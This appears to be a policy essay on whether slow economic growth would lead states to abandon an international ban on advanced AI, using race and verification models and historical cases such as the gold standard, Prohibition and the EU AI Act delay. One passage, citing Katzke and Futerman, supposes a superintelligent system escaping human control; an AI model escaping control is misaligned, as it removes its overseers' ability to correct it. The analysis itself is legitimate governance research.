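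Suppose the first country to build AGI gets 10 more than the second. A cautious country has a 50% chance of being first if its rival is also cautious and a 20% chance if its rival accelerates. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which adds 3 to its expected payoff. If accelerating also creates a shared risk that lowers each country's expected payoff by 5, a country does better by staying cautious in a game played only once. In the repeated game, income earned before AGI arrives also matters. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country stays cautious as long as accelerating alone would earn it less than about 0.22 extra per round. If the chance is 1%, the limit falls to about 0.02, because the country would collect the extra income for about a hundred rounds on average.

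Ordinary income therefore matters more the further off AGI is. A ban that works would keep AGI far off, so the temptation to leave would come less from the hope of world dominance and more from the money a country could make every year. This supports the third premise, though the model does not fit a ban exactly. In the model, cautious countries still develop AI, and their choices don't affect the chance that AGI arrives. In reality, leaving a ban would bring AGI and its danger closer.

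Slow growth would also weaken the usual punishment for defection. In a repeated game, countries can agree that if one accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI is far off, this threat works if mutual caution earns both countries more than mutual racing. Under a ban, racing might earn them more. If both grew by 0.5% a year under the ban and expected 3% in a race, the punishment would make them richer, and only the danger of the race would deter them from accelerating.

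### How much risk people would accept for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. He assumes that AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, with a one-off chance that it kills everyone. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average annual consumption per person, so people have a lot to lose.

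The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's income adds the same satisfaction whether they are rich or poor. If γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before, and satisfaction approaches a limit as income grows. The table shows Jones's results, which assume 2% growth without AI, and what his formula gives if that growth is only 0.3%.

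| γ | Acceptable risk if growth without AI is 2% | If it is 0.3% | If it is 2% and AI also halves death rates | If it is 0.3% and AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 43% | 57% | 62% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 10.3% | 29% | 33% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 5.3% | 27% | 29% |

With γ at 2 or 3, slow growth makes people willing to accept two or three times as much risk. This is the best theoretical support for the third premise, because it depends on people's own interests rather than on envy or anger. But the acceptable risk remains below the 15% in Roussel and colleagues' model, so people who cared only about income should still refuse the gamble. They would take it if γ were close to 1. Jones finds that case unappealing, because it implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction if AI promised infinite income.

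The prospect of longer lives raises the risk people would accept much more than slow growth does. Jones assumes that AI might cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. With γ at 2, people would then accept a 29% risk even if their economy were already growing by 2% a year, and slow growth raises that by only four percentage points. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money does. A government under a ban might therefore face more pressure from patients than from people who want a pay rise. Bostrom gives a similar reason for wanting only a short delay.

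Richer people accept less risk for growth, because they have more to lose and extra money does less for them. With γ at 2 and no change in death rates, a country that consumes a quarter as much per person as the United States should accept a risk of about 21%, compared with 4.9% for the United States. A ban would therefore be hardest to keep in poor countries. Few of them could build superintelligence themselves, but they could host data centres for companies that had left stricter countries.

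This also means that growth would make a ban easier to keep. Over a century of 2% growth, the acceptable risk would fall from 4.9% to about 0.7%. Over a century of 0.3% growth, it would fall only from 10.3% to about 7.6%, so a stagnant society would stay almost as willing to take risks as it was when it agreed to the ban. If γ were near 1, the difference between the two societies would be small.

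Jones models a society with no rivals, in which whoever makes the decision counts everyone's welfare equally. A country that counted only its own people would accept the same risk, because population cancels out of his formula. But it would impose that risk on the whole world and might keep most of the gain, so other countries would have good reason to stop it.

### Falling behind a country that leaves

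Seeing another country prosper could also make people under a ban want to leave it. Suppose two countries start with equal incomes, and one leaves the ban and grows by 5% a year while the other keeps to it. Forecasts of growth with advanced AI range from hardly any change to far more than 5%.

| Years after the first country leaves | Its income compared with a country growing 0.5% | Compared with a country growing 2% |
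|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 20 | 2.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 30 | 3.7 times | 2.4 times |

After thirty years, the gap would be 2.4 times even if the country that stayed in the ban grew normally, and 3.7 times if it stagnated. Most of the incentive to leave comes from the rival's AI, which would exist whether or not the ban caused slow growth.

The gap in output would also become a gap in military spending, which a government would find harder to ignore than its people's envy. If both countries spent 3% of output on their armed forces, the one that left the ban would be spending 3.7 times as much after thirty years. To match it, the other would have to spend about 11% of its output, with little growth to pay for the increase.

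The economist Lester Thurow, who wrote *The Zero-Sum Society* (1980), thought that people in a country that stopped growing would not stay content while other countries got richer. Friedman's account of how people judge their incomes suggests the same, since those who were little richer than their parents would also be falling behind people abroad.

Japan and Italy are partial counter-examples, since both fell behind faster-growing countries for decades without political collapse. But neither could restore growth by repealing one law, as a country under a ban could.

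The first country to leave a worldwide AI ban would not be behind anyone outside it, so it would have to want growth or power for its own sake. Once it left, the remaining countries would be under pressure to follow for fear of falling behind, even if their economies were healthy. They might still gain something by buying the cheaper goods and medicines that the first country produced. Slow growth therefore matters most for the first departure.

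### Cheating, withdrawal and renegotiation

What a country can gain by leaving a ban depends on how it leaves. A country that secretly cheats hopes to build superintelligence before anybody notices, so it gains only if it can stay ahead after it is caught. A country that withdraws openly gives up this head start, because its rivals can begin racing the same day, but it can use advanced AI throughout its economy. If the parties renegotiate, they loosen the limits together without anyone breaking the agreement. A government that stops enforcing the ban without withdrawing gives its companies much of the benefit of withdrawal while officially denying any change.

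Slow growth is a stronger reason to withdraw or renegotiate than to cheat. A hidden data centre might produce a new weapon, but it could not raise a country's growth from 0.5% to 5%. Millions of people would have to use the AI at work to do that, and other governments would notice. A country that cheats is more likely to be after military power, which it would be tempted to seek even if its economy were booming.

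If slow growth hurts every country in a ban, they all have a shared reason to loosen it, so renegotiation should be easier than when only one country is unhappy. Under Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, an American research group, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040 (Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026). According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. A country five years from a scheduled restart has much less reason to leave than one that faces a permanent ban.

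In *Part III* of a study of AI chips that can enforce rules on their own use, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe another way to loosen limits gradually. After a serious AI accident, governments could forbid all large computations, then approve types of work one by one as they became confident each was safe. They could design the chips so that the rules could only become more permissive. But a fixed computing limit weakens as methods improve, so a rule that nobody could tighten might become too loose even if nobody changed it.

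### What would keep states in

Verification makes cheating less profitable by shortening the cheat's head start. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that each get a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to a pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival finds out too late and 1.0 if the rival finds out in time. With these payoffs, a 32% chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time is enough to make cheating no better than keeping to the pause.

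Slow growth would make this harder. If it lowered the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.0, inspectors would need a 55% chance of catching a cheat in time. Each country would also be willing to pay less for inspections, because it would have less to lose if the agreement collapsed. In Gan's example, the agreement could not hold even on the first day if the value fell to 2.0. A fall to 2.3 would cut how long it could hold from about 19 months to under four. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and no evidence supports them, but the example shows that an agreement near its limit can fail after a fairly small loss of value.

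The agreement also weakens with time in Gan's model, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Two years later it would need less than six months, so inspectors would have to detect cheating sooner. The agreement would hold for about 32 months if inspections cost half as much, or for about 25 months at the original cost if both countries had to do the same safety research. Both periods are far shorter than a generation. But a stagnant world would probably buy fewer chips, and a limit on new data centres would slow the growth of computing power further. Slow economic growth could therefore make verification easier even while it made the ban less attractive.

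Rivals of equal strength have more trouble sustaining an agreement. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's original inspection cost, the two countries could not sustain an agreement at all, though they could start one at half that cost.

Aarne and Petrie reach a more hopeful result with a simpler model. They set the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and the value of winning a race at 1.5, and assume racing carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. A country then gains by cheating only if it has more than a 74% chance of winning the race that follows. They think fast detection could make odds that good very unlikely. But if slow growth made keeping the agreement worth a third less, a country would gain by cheating at odds of about 50%, which an evenly matched country would have without a head start. The risk of catastrophe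 would then have to be much higher than 10% to keep the country in the agreement.

Verification could rely partly on the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie suggest building a tamper-resistant processor into each AI chip to report how the owner uses the chip or to block forbidden uses. Inspectors would take some finished chips apart to check them. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered chips. Blocking may be less stable than reporting, because a country that found a way round the block could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

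Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) think the checks in the latest version of their proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would be good enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted them now. They warn that new AI methods could make the checks less effective, and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt them. The checks also can't stop a country from leaving openly, because they only detect secret violations.

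Sanctions can deter open withdrawal, but only if they cost more than AI brings in. If trade sanctions cut a country's output by 5%, but leaving the ban raises its growth from 0.5% to 5% a year, it would make up the loss in a little over a year. A 20% cut would take about five years to make up. If AI adds only 0.07 percentage points to annual growth, which is Acemoglu's near-term estimate, even the 5% loss would take more than seventy years to recover. Sanctions therefore deter less the more AI adds to growth. Cutting off the supply of AI chips would work better than an ordinary trade embargo, because it would limit the growth that a country leaves the ban to get.

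Fear of the technology can keep a country in a ban even if it expects to win a race. In Aarne and Petrie's model, if winning is worth 1.5, a country that puts the chance of catastrophe above two-thirds never gains by racing, however likely it is to win. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it dangerous. If superintelligence would give one country decisive military power, its rivals might go to war to prevent that, and a system that powerful would be a disaster if it escaped control. They conclude that states mainly need to trust each other, since each would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Root (2026) similarly finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that risks that build up over time could lead states to cooperate.

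But strong fear of catastrophe can also make the threat of a race less believable. In one version of Gan's model, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting than restart its own programme if it caught the follower cheating. A follower that knew this would not fear being caught. The leader's threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. A ban between frightened countries may therefore need other punishments, such as sanctions or destroying the cheat's chips.

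Doubt that leaving would bring gains may do as much as fear to keep governments in a ban. If weak links hold back growth for a decade or two, as Jones expects, a government that left would face blame and sanctions long before it saw much extra income. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president has four years to show results, which may conflict with the country's long-term interests. That short horizon would help sustain the ban, but if AI raised incomes quickly, it would instead weaken it. A single country that left and visibly prospered could also remove other governments' doubt.

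## Bans and treaties under economic strain

In theory, slow growth should make a state more willing to leave an AI ban, because it lowers the value of staying in. Governments have kept some earlier bans and treaties through hard times and given up others, and these cases show how much economic strain mattered in practice.

Economic strain can end a ban that would otherwise have lasted, or it can merely hasten the end of a ban that was already going to fall. Suppose a government repeals an unpopular law during a recession, a year before an election that the law's opponents were sure to win. The recession ended the law only a year early. The third premise, that the troubles of slow growth push states to defect, requires strain to cause the end of a ban, or at least to bring it forward by many years.

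Most of these cases involved slumps or price shocks that lasted a few years, so they are better evidence about a recession at the start of an AI ban than about generations of slow growth.

### The gold standard in the 1930s

By the late 1920s most large economies were on the gold standard, under which governments promised to exchange their currencies for a fixed amount of gold. This resembled a ban on a technology, because governments gave up a tool that could raise output for fear of the harm it might cause. The tool was the freedom to issue more money and let the currency fall, and the feared harm was inflation. During the Depression, Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, while France stayed on it until 1936.

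Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, compared ten European countries to see whether leaving had helped. They set each country's industrial output and the gold value of its currency at 100 in 1929, then fitted a line through the figures for 1935:

output = 153.9 − 0.69 × gold value

The pound had fallen to 59, where the line gives an output of 113, while the franc was still at 100, where it gives 85. A country that devalued as much as Britain could expect industrial output about a third higher than a country that did not devalue. Ten countries are a small sample, and Germany and Belgium fit the line poorly.

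Devaluation helped economies recover by making their exports cheaper abroad, raising prices faster than wages so that firms could hire at a profit, and letting central banks cut interest rates with less worry about losing gold. Eichengreen and Sachs reject the idea that growth caused the devaluations, because every devaluation came before the recovery and the faster-growing countries were gaining gold, so nothing was forcing them to devalue.

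They also found that a country's willingness to leave the gold standard depended largely on its experience in the 1920s. Britain had gone back to its old gold price in 1925 and gave it up with little regret. The French had lived through a series of currency crises between 1922 and 1926, and neither the public nor the politicians would consider devaluing again until 1936. Nearly every country was under strain, which explains why they all left in the end, but France took five years longer than Britain because it remembered those crises.

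Memories of events about ten years earlier kept France on gold while its neighbours visibly recovered. An AI ban would have no such support unless an AI disaster had come first, since its supporters fear something nobody has lived through. Even then the memory would fade, and a ban that lasted a century would depend on people who had only read about the disaster.

Each country that devalued took export sales from those still on gold, which also made it harder for them to stay. Eichengreen and Sachs conclude that single devaluations did hurt the neighbours, but they think all countries would have recovered sooner if more had devalued together. An AI ban could unravel in the same way, but leaving it together would be much more dangerous than leaving gold together, because it would start the race the ban was meant to prevent.

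Germany never formally devalued its currency, but its government controlled the movement of money across its borders, which had much the same effect. A state could similarly keep an AI ban in law without enforcing it.

### American Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment banned the production and sale of alcohol in the United States from January 1920 until its repeal in December 1933, during the Depression. Historians usually say the country repealed it because people kept drinking and the government could not afford to stop them. Boudreaux and Pritchard argue in *The Price of Prohibition* that Congress wanted the tax revenue from legal alcohol.

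For decades before the First World War, liquor taxes supplied about a third of federal revenue, so the government could not easily do without them. The new income tax changed that by growing from about 16% of federal revenue in 1916 to almost two-thirds in 1918. Congress passed the law behind this increase in October 1917 and proposed the Prohibition amendment two months later. The Depression cut income tax receipts by 60% between 1930 and 1933, after adjusting for prices, and total revenue by 37%. In 1932 the Democrats promised repeal "to provide therefrom a proper and needed revenue". Liquor taxes rose from 2% of federal revenue in 1933 to 9% in 1934 and 13% in 1936.

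Boudreaux and Pritchard accept that public opinion also helped end Prohibition, but doubt that it would have been enough alone. Few people called for outright repeal before 1930, and unpopular laws often remain law because nobody gains much by removing them. Several American states, for example, kept laws against adultery long after they stopped enforcing them. Congress could have satisfied voters who only wanted to drink by ending funding for enforcement, but it could not openly tax alcohol while the Constitution banned the trade.

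A leader of the repeal campaign in the House said in 1934 that without the revenue argument, repealing Prohibition would have taken at least ten more years. If he was right, the Depression affected when repeal happened more than whether it happened, though ten years is a long time compared with the fourteen that Prohibition lasted. Canada's experience also suggests that repeal didn't depend on the Depression. Most of its provinces had dropped their own prohibition laws by the end of 1927, although they too liked the revenue from selling alcohol.

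The country as a whole gained much less from repeal than the government did. Vitaliano (2015), in *Repeal Of Prohibition*, estimated the net benefit at about 0.33% of output a year between 1934 and 1937, after counting the extra road accidents, with a 16% chance that there was no net benefit. Liquor taxes rose from 2% to 13% of revenue, which gave the Treasury about an eighth more money than if they had stayed at 2% and other receipts had been the same.

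Slow growth might therefore end an AI ban through the government's budget, even if voters were fairly content. A finance minister with an ageing population and little growth would have good reason to look for new revenue. When Prohibition ended, the Treasury could tax beer from the first month, but revenue from AI would take longer to arrive. If taxes took a constant share of output and AI added two percentage points a year to growth, revenue would be about an eighth higher after six years than under the ban. A government that expected to lose power before then would gain little from repeal, unless it could tax the AI companies directly.

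### Belgium's nuclear phase-out

In 2003 Belgium passed a law to close its seven nuclear reactors by 2025 and to build no more. In May 2025 its parliament repealed the law by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions, according to DW, the German broadcaster. The energy minister, Mathieu Bihet, called the vote decisive for the country's economic and strategic future.

The Brussels Times' *'A new energy era'* links the decision to keep Belgium's two newest reactors open for ten more years to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the pressure on prices that followed. But parliament had already amended the phase-out law in 2013 and 2015 to let two older reactors run for another ten years. Two of the larger parties had wanted to scrap the law for years but could not while the Greens, who had pushed for the phase-out, were in government. The price shock led a government that included the Greens to keep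 two reactors, but repeal came only after an election and a new coalition.

Germany relied heavily on Russian gas and had an equally severe price shock. Its government kept its last three reactors open for a few extra months, then closed them in April 2023. The energy crisis therefore did not force governments to give up their phase-outs, though in Belgium it hastened a change that strong parties already wanted. World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear* reports that Denmark, which ruled out nuclear power in the 1980s, was reconsidering it in 2025.

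Repealing Belgium's nuclear phase-out did not bring its reactors back. By the end of 2025 five of the seven had closed, two of them after parliament voted to end the phase-out. In April 2026 the government began talks to buy the whole fleet, including the closed reactors, from the French company Engie. The two sides have missed two target dates, set a third for 12 December, and still disagree about the price, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Bart De Wever has drafted laws to force a sale if the talks fail. The government has also stopped the dismantling of closed reactors, and critics quoted in Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Belgiens riskante Wende in der Atompolitik* expect safety problems and losses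 in the billions.

An AI ban might become similarly hard to reverse over time. Five years into a freeze, a country would still have its data centres and most of its researchers, and it could resume training stronger models within months. After fifty years, few people would have ever trained one, and the factories for advanced chips might have closed or turned to other products. Leaving the ban would then require heavy spending before it brought any economic benefit. This would help the ban last through its later decades, when slow growth would be at its worst.

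### The delay to the European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, forbids a few uses of AI, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and imposes strict rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. It does not limit how capable AI may become, as an AI ban would, but it is relevant here because lawmakers loosened it for economic reasons almost at once.

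The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. They took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Most of the rules for high-risk AI, due to apply from August 2026, will now apply from December 2027. The rules for AI built into products such as lifts and toys have moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

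Officials gave two reasons for the delay. The European Commission described the Omnibus as part of a plan to boost Europe's competitiveness. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) reports that the Commission also wanted to cut red tape and head off criticism from large technology companies, after business and the American government had opposed Europe's technology rules. The other reason, given in the preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was that technical standards were not ready and national authorities were behind schedule, which made compliance harder than lawmakers had expected.

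The second reason was real. The bodies that write the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. Companies could hardly have followed the rules on time without knowing in detail what they required, so a delay was likely even in a boom. Worry about competitiveness probably made the delay longer and easier to pass. Europe was not in a recession when the Commission proposed it, but politicians were worried about falling behind the United States. That worry is closer than a recession to the pressure that a state in an AI ban would feel if another had left.

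The Omnibus kept the Act's outright prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025, and added a ban on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026. Lawmakers postponed rules that many businesses found expensive, but extended bans that hardly anyone would defend breaking. A ban on superintelligence alone might be treated like those prohibitions, since few companies would lose a product they already sell. A ban on all AI that matches human workers would be closer to the postponed high-risk rules, because thousands of firms would notice what it cost them.

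Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and complains that the Omnibus only bought time, with mostly cosmetic changes. That is a little too strong, because the amending law also narrows the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems will count as high-risk, and softens companies' duty to ensure their staff understand AI. But Raposo is right that most of the high-risk rules are still on the books. Whether the delay was a pause or the start of a retreat will be clearer in late 2027, when lawmakers will either let the rules apply or postpone them again.

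### Bans that governments kept

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveys arms control and environmental treaties as models for an AI agreement. The treaties on the ozone layer, which 198 states have joined, are among the most successful. The first, in 1985, committed its members mainly to research. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that destroy ozone, chiefly CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, sprays and foam.

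Russia's output fell by about 40% during the 1990s, and in 1995 it told the other members of the Montreal Protocol that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. It stayed in the treaty, and production stopped in 2000 after foreign donors paid to close its CFC factories. Economic strain delayed Russia's compliance by about four years, and a modest amount of money solved the problem because other chemicals could do the same jobs. Aid could not so easily replace the growth that a country gave up under a broad AI ban, at least if the higher growth forecasts are right.

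Some factories later cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China, where manufacturers were using it to make cheap insulating foam. Emissions fell after the authorities acted. The factories cheated to cut ordinary business costs, and economic strain had little to do with it, since China's economy was growing fast. Scientists detected the cheating by sampling the air, which would not reveal a hidden AI project.

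The norm against cloning people has also held. In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then outlawed cloning human babies, and nobody is known to have produced one. But the norm has never been under economic strain, because a recession gives a government no reason to clone people. Although the norm is good evidence that moral disgust can restrain scientists for decades, it is little help in predicting whether a ban can survive when breaking it would make a country rich.

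Governments could gain military power by breaking the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but none of its 189 members has withdrawn, as Finke notes. Yet after joining, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. The convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet government could keep its weapons and still have the reputation of a member.

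Slow growth did not cause this cheating. The Soviet Union began to expand its programme in the early 1970s, when its economy was still growing steadily, and one motive was the belief that the Americans were cheating too. The timing and motive fit the view that states cheat secretly mainly for military power. Economic trouble probably helped to end the programme, since Yeltsin's government was short of money and wanted Western aid. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of breaking the convention, and Russia accuses the United States of the same.

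### Fifty years and longer

People who think an AI ban could last point to other technologies that governments, scientists or campaigners have held back. Nobody has routinely used nuclear explosions to dig canals, or built the spaceship powered by nuclear bombs that American engineers designed in the late 1950s. Opposition has even stopped some research into deliberately cooling the planet. The largest nuclear bomb ever tested exploded in 1961, and treaties against testing have probably helped prevent larger tests. After a Chinese scientist produced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, China imprisoned him.

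The restrictions lasted through the oil shocks of the 1970s, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the financial crisis of 2008, so a ban can outlast a slump. For most of them, though, a slump did not change what anyone would gain by breaking the ban. The restriction on human challenge trials is a better test. In these trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, which can show much faster whether a vaccine works, but regulators have made them very rare. In 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic cut world output by about 3%, and a faster vaccine would have been worth trillions of dollars. Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines early, but no Western government allowed a challenge trial in time to speed up the first vaccines. Britain's small trial began in 2021, when vaccines were already in use. The restriction held despite the extreme strain, although the emergency was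 short.

Those who use these cases to defend a long AI ban concede that most of the evidence covers about fifty years, and that there is much less evidence about whether a ban could last a thousand years. They think fifty years is still a useful guide to a hundred. In their view, a very long ban would have to persuade each new generation that it was worth keeping, and even a police state would not last if nobody believed in it.

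Two older bans lasted more than fifty years in economies that hardly grew. In 1371 the first Ming emperor of China forbade private sea trade. Smugglers broke the ban constantly, and in the 1550s pirates ravaged the coast. In 1567 the court legalised private trade from one port in Fujian and taxed it, partly to pay for the region's defence. Japan's shoguns forbade their subjects to travel abroad in the 1630s and limited European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki. Both restrictions lasted more than two centuries.

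Generations of near-zero growth did not bring down either ban. In China, lost revenue and disorder led the court to loosen the ban after almost two hundred years, though not to abolish it. In Japan, the ban lasted until the warships of faster-growing countries forced the ports open. But neither government had to win an election, and most of their subjects did not know what they were missing. A democratic government would have to defend an AI ban to voters who knew what they were giving up.

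### Whether downturns predict withdrawal

The withdrawals in Finke's survey are too few for statistics, but their timing is worth a look. Most came when the economy of the country that left was growing:

| Country and treaty | Notice of withdrawal | State of its economy | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | 1934 | Growing fast after it left the gold standard in 1931 | Wanted a larger navy than the treaty allowed |
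| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1993, reversed within months | Collapsing after the loss of Soviet trade | Dispute over nuclear inspections |
| United States, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 2001 | Coming out of a mild recession | Wanted missile defences |
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 2003 | Recovering slightly from famine | Cited American hostility |
| United States, Paris Agreement | 2019 and 2025 | Growing | Cost to the American economy |

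Of these withdrawals, only North Korea's 1993 notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came during an economic collapse, and the reason it gave was military. Only the United States cited economic cost, when it withdrew from the Paris climate agreement, and both times its economy was doing well. Both withdrawals came after a president who had campaigned against the agreement took office, and the state of the economy made little difference.

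Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied about 200 withdrawals from international organisations since 1945 and linked them mainly to a country's political differences with other members and to departures by other states. Unlike leaving an AI ban, leaving an organisation such as UNESCO does little to raise a country's income. But the finding that departures spread matches what happened to the gold standard, and it suggests that the first state to leave an AI ban would matter more than the average growth rate of the states inside it.

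### How an AI ban compares

The cases differ on four points that should affect how well a ban stands up to strain. The table sets out each one, along with an AI ban:

| Ban or treaty | Gain from leaving | Whether people could see the gain | Substitutes for those who stayed in | Whether a state could leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold standard (given up) | Industrial output about a third higher by 1935 | Yes, in the recovery of their neighbours | Controls on money crossing the border | Yes |
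| US Prohibition (given up) | About 0.3% of output a year; an eighth more federal revenue | Yes, in tax receipts | Illegal alcohol | Yes |
| Belgian nuclear phase-out (given up) | More electricity produced at home | Partly, in energy bills | Gas, imports, wind and solar power | Yes |
| EU high-risk AI rules (delayed) | Lower costs for companies | Mostly to the companies | AI for uses that are not high-risk | The EU could, but a single member state could not |
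| Ozone treaties (kept) | Very small | No | Other chemicals | Yes, at a cost in trade |
| Norm against human cloning (kept) | Almost none | No | Fertility treatment | Yes |
| Ban on biological weapons (kept, with secret cheating) | Military and uncertain | No | Other weapons | Yes |
| AI ban | From almost nothing to most future income | Hardly, until one state leaves | Existing AI, if the ban is a freeze | Very few states could |

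Governments dropped or delayed the bans with visible economic costs and kept those that cost little. This pattern is only suggestive, because there are few cases and researchers remember famous failures more easily than dull successes.

The gain from leaving an AI ban could be among the smallest or the largest in the table. On Acemoglu's low estimate of what AI adds to growth, the gain would take about five years to match that from repealing Prohibition. On the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario, output would be a third higher after about sixteen years, a gain similar to that from leaving the gold standard but much slower to arrive. The fastest forecasts imply a gain far larger than in any of the other cases.

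Under a worldwide ban, people would at first have no country outside it to compare themselves with, so the gains from leaving would be easier to ignore than they were for the French in 1935, who were still on the gold standard after some of their neighbours had left. They would still have forecasts of those gains, and if the ban had taken away existing AI tools, they would remember what they had lost. Once one country left, the ban would be in the same position as the gold standard after Britain left it in 1931.

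If a ban froze AI at its current level, companies could use existing AI instead of more advanced systems, as refrigerator makers used other chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. A ban that rolled AI back would leave companies with much less. Under either kind of ban, there would be no replacement for AI that could do research by itself.

An AI ban looks strongest in that few countries would gain much by leaving it on their own. Any government could abandon the gold standard with an announcement, but building advanced AI takes enormous numbers of chips that only a few companies can make. A small state that left the ban would therefore get little unless a chip-making country helped it. The United States and China could leave by themselves, so the ban would depend mostly on those two. Cheaper chips would gradually let other states leave too.

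## Whether an AI ban would undermine itself

According to the argument against an AI ban, the ban would undermine itself by slowing growth, which would strain politics and lead governments to stop enforcing the ban or leave it. *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) explains in general terms how an institution can bring about its own end. Every institution changes the society around it. It undermines itself if those changes shrink the range of conditions in which people would choose to keep it, and reinforces itself if they widen that range.

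An AI ban could both undermine and reinforce itself. In the model of a state deciding whether to leave, slow growth made leaving more attractive, so fewer governments would stay. But a ban would also change which industries exist, what people know how to build and what voters want, and some of these changes would make the ban easier to keep.

### Whether the loop would end the ban or settle

If a government under pressure from slow growth lets companies train somewhat stronger AI than the ban allows, the new AI adds to growth and eases that pressure. The government then has less reason to abandon the ban altogether. The ban could therefore last for decades with lax enforcement, much as many countries keep speed limits that most drivers slightly break.

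Rivalry between governments could keep the number of violations from levelling off. Suppose economic strain leads governments to overlook 10 forbidden AI projects, and each project leads rival governments to overlook *r* more. If *r* is 0.5, the 10 projects lead to 5 more, then 2.5 more, and the total approaches 20. If *r* is 0.9, the total approaches 100. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit and the ban collapses. Now suppose the economic growth from each project eases the strain enough that governments overlook 0.3 fewer projects. An *r* of 1.2 then has the same effect as an *r* of 0.9, and the total approaches 100 instead of growing without limit.

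Secret military projects would push a ban towards collapse because they frighten rivals without raising anyone's income. Commercial projects that a government quietly tolerates would threaten it less because they bring some growth. But even a stable ban can fail at its purpose, because one of the 100 projects might build superintelligence. A ban that stops AI well below the dangerous level could still work with some lax enforcement, but a ban on superintelligence alone could not.

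Jacobs and Weaver (2010) think in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change* that policies very commonly create opposition to themselves, but they question whether this opposition usually drives change, because its effects depend on other conditions. It tends to matter when organised groups suffer losses they did not expect, when politicians can exploit voters' dislike of losses, or when an attractive alternative appears. A ban that rolled back existing AI would therefore rouse voters more than one that only froze development. An alternative might appear at any time, for example if researchers found a way to build strong AI that people could reliably control.

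The weakest step in the loop is from slow growth to political strain. Researchers have measured only small effects of slow growth on zero-sum belief and on votes for the far right. The effect on beliefs would also not appear until the first generation raised under slow growth had grown up, and cheaper computers might end the ban before then.

Slow growth could also lead to defection from an AI ban more directly, without political instability. People who expect little growth have more to gain from gambling on AI, and a government short of revenue might want to tax an AI industry, as the American government wanted to tax alcohol when it ended Prohibition. Critics of AI bans would have a better argument if they relied on these incentives instead of claiming that stagnant societies collapse.

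### Forces that could keep a ban in place

People who think others' gains come at their expense have reason to want AI kept out. Suppose AI would raise an economy's output from 100 to 120, but workers' income would fall from 60 to 55. The owners could pay the workers 10 in compensation and still be 15 better off. Workers who don't expect to see that money will vote to keep the ban, even though it makes the country poorer. If slow growth makes zero-sum beliefs more common, it may strengthen the ban.

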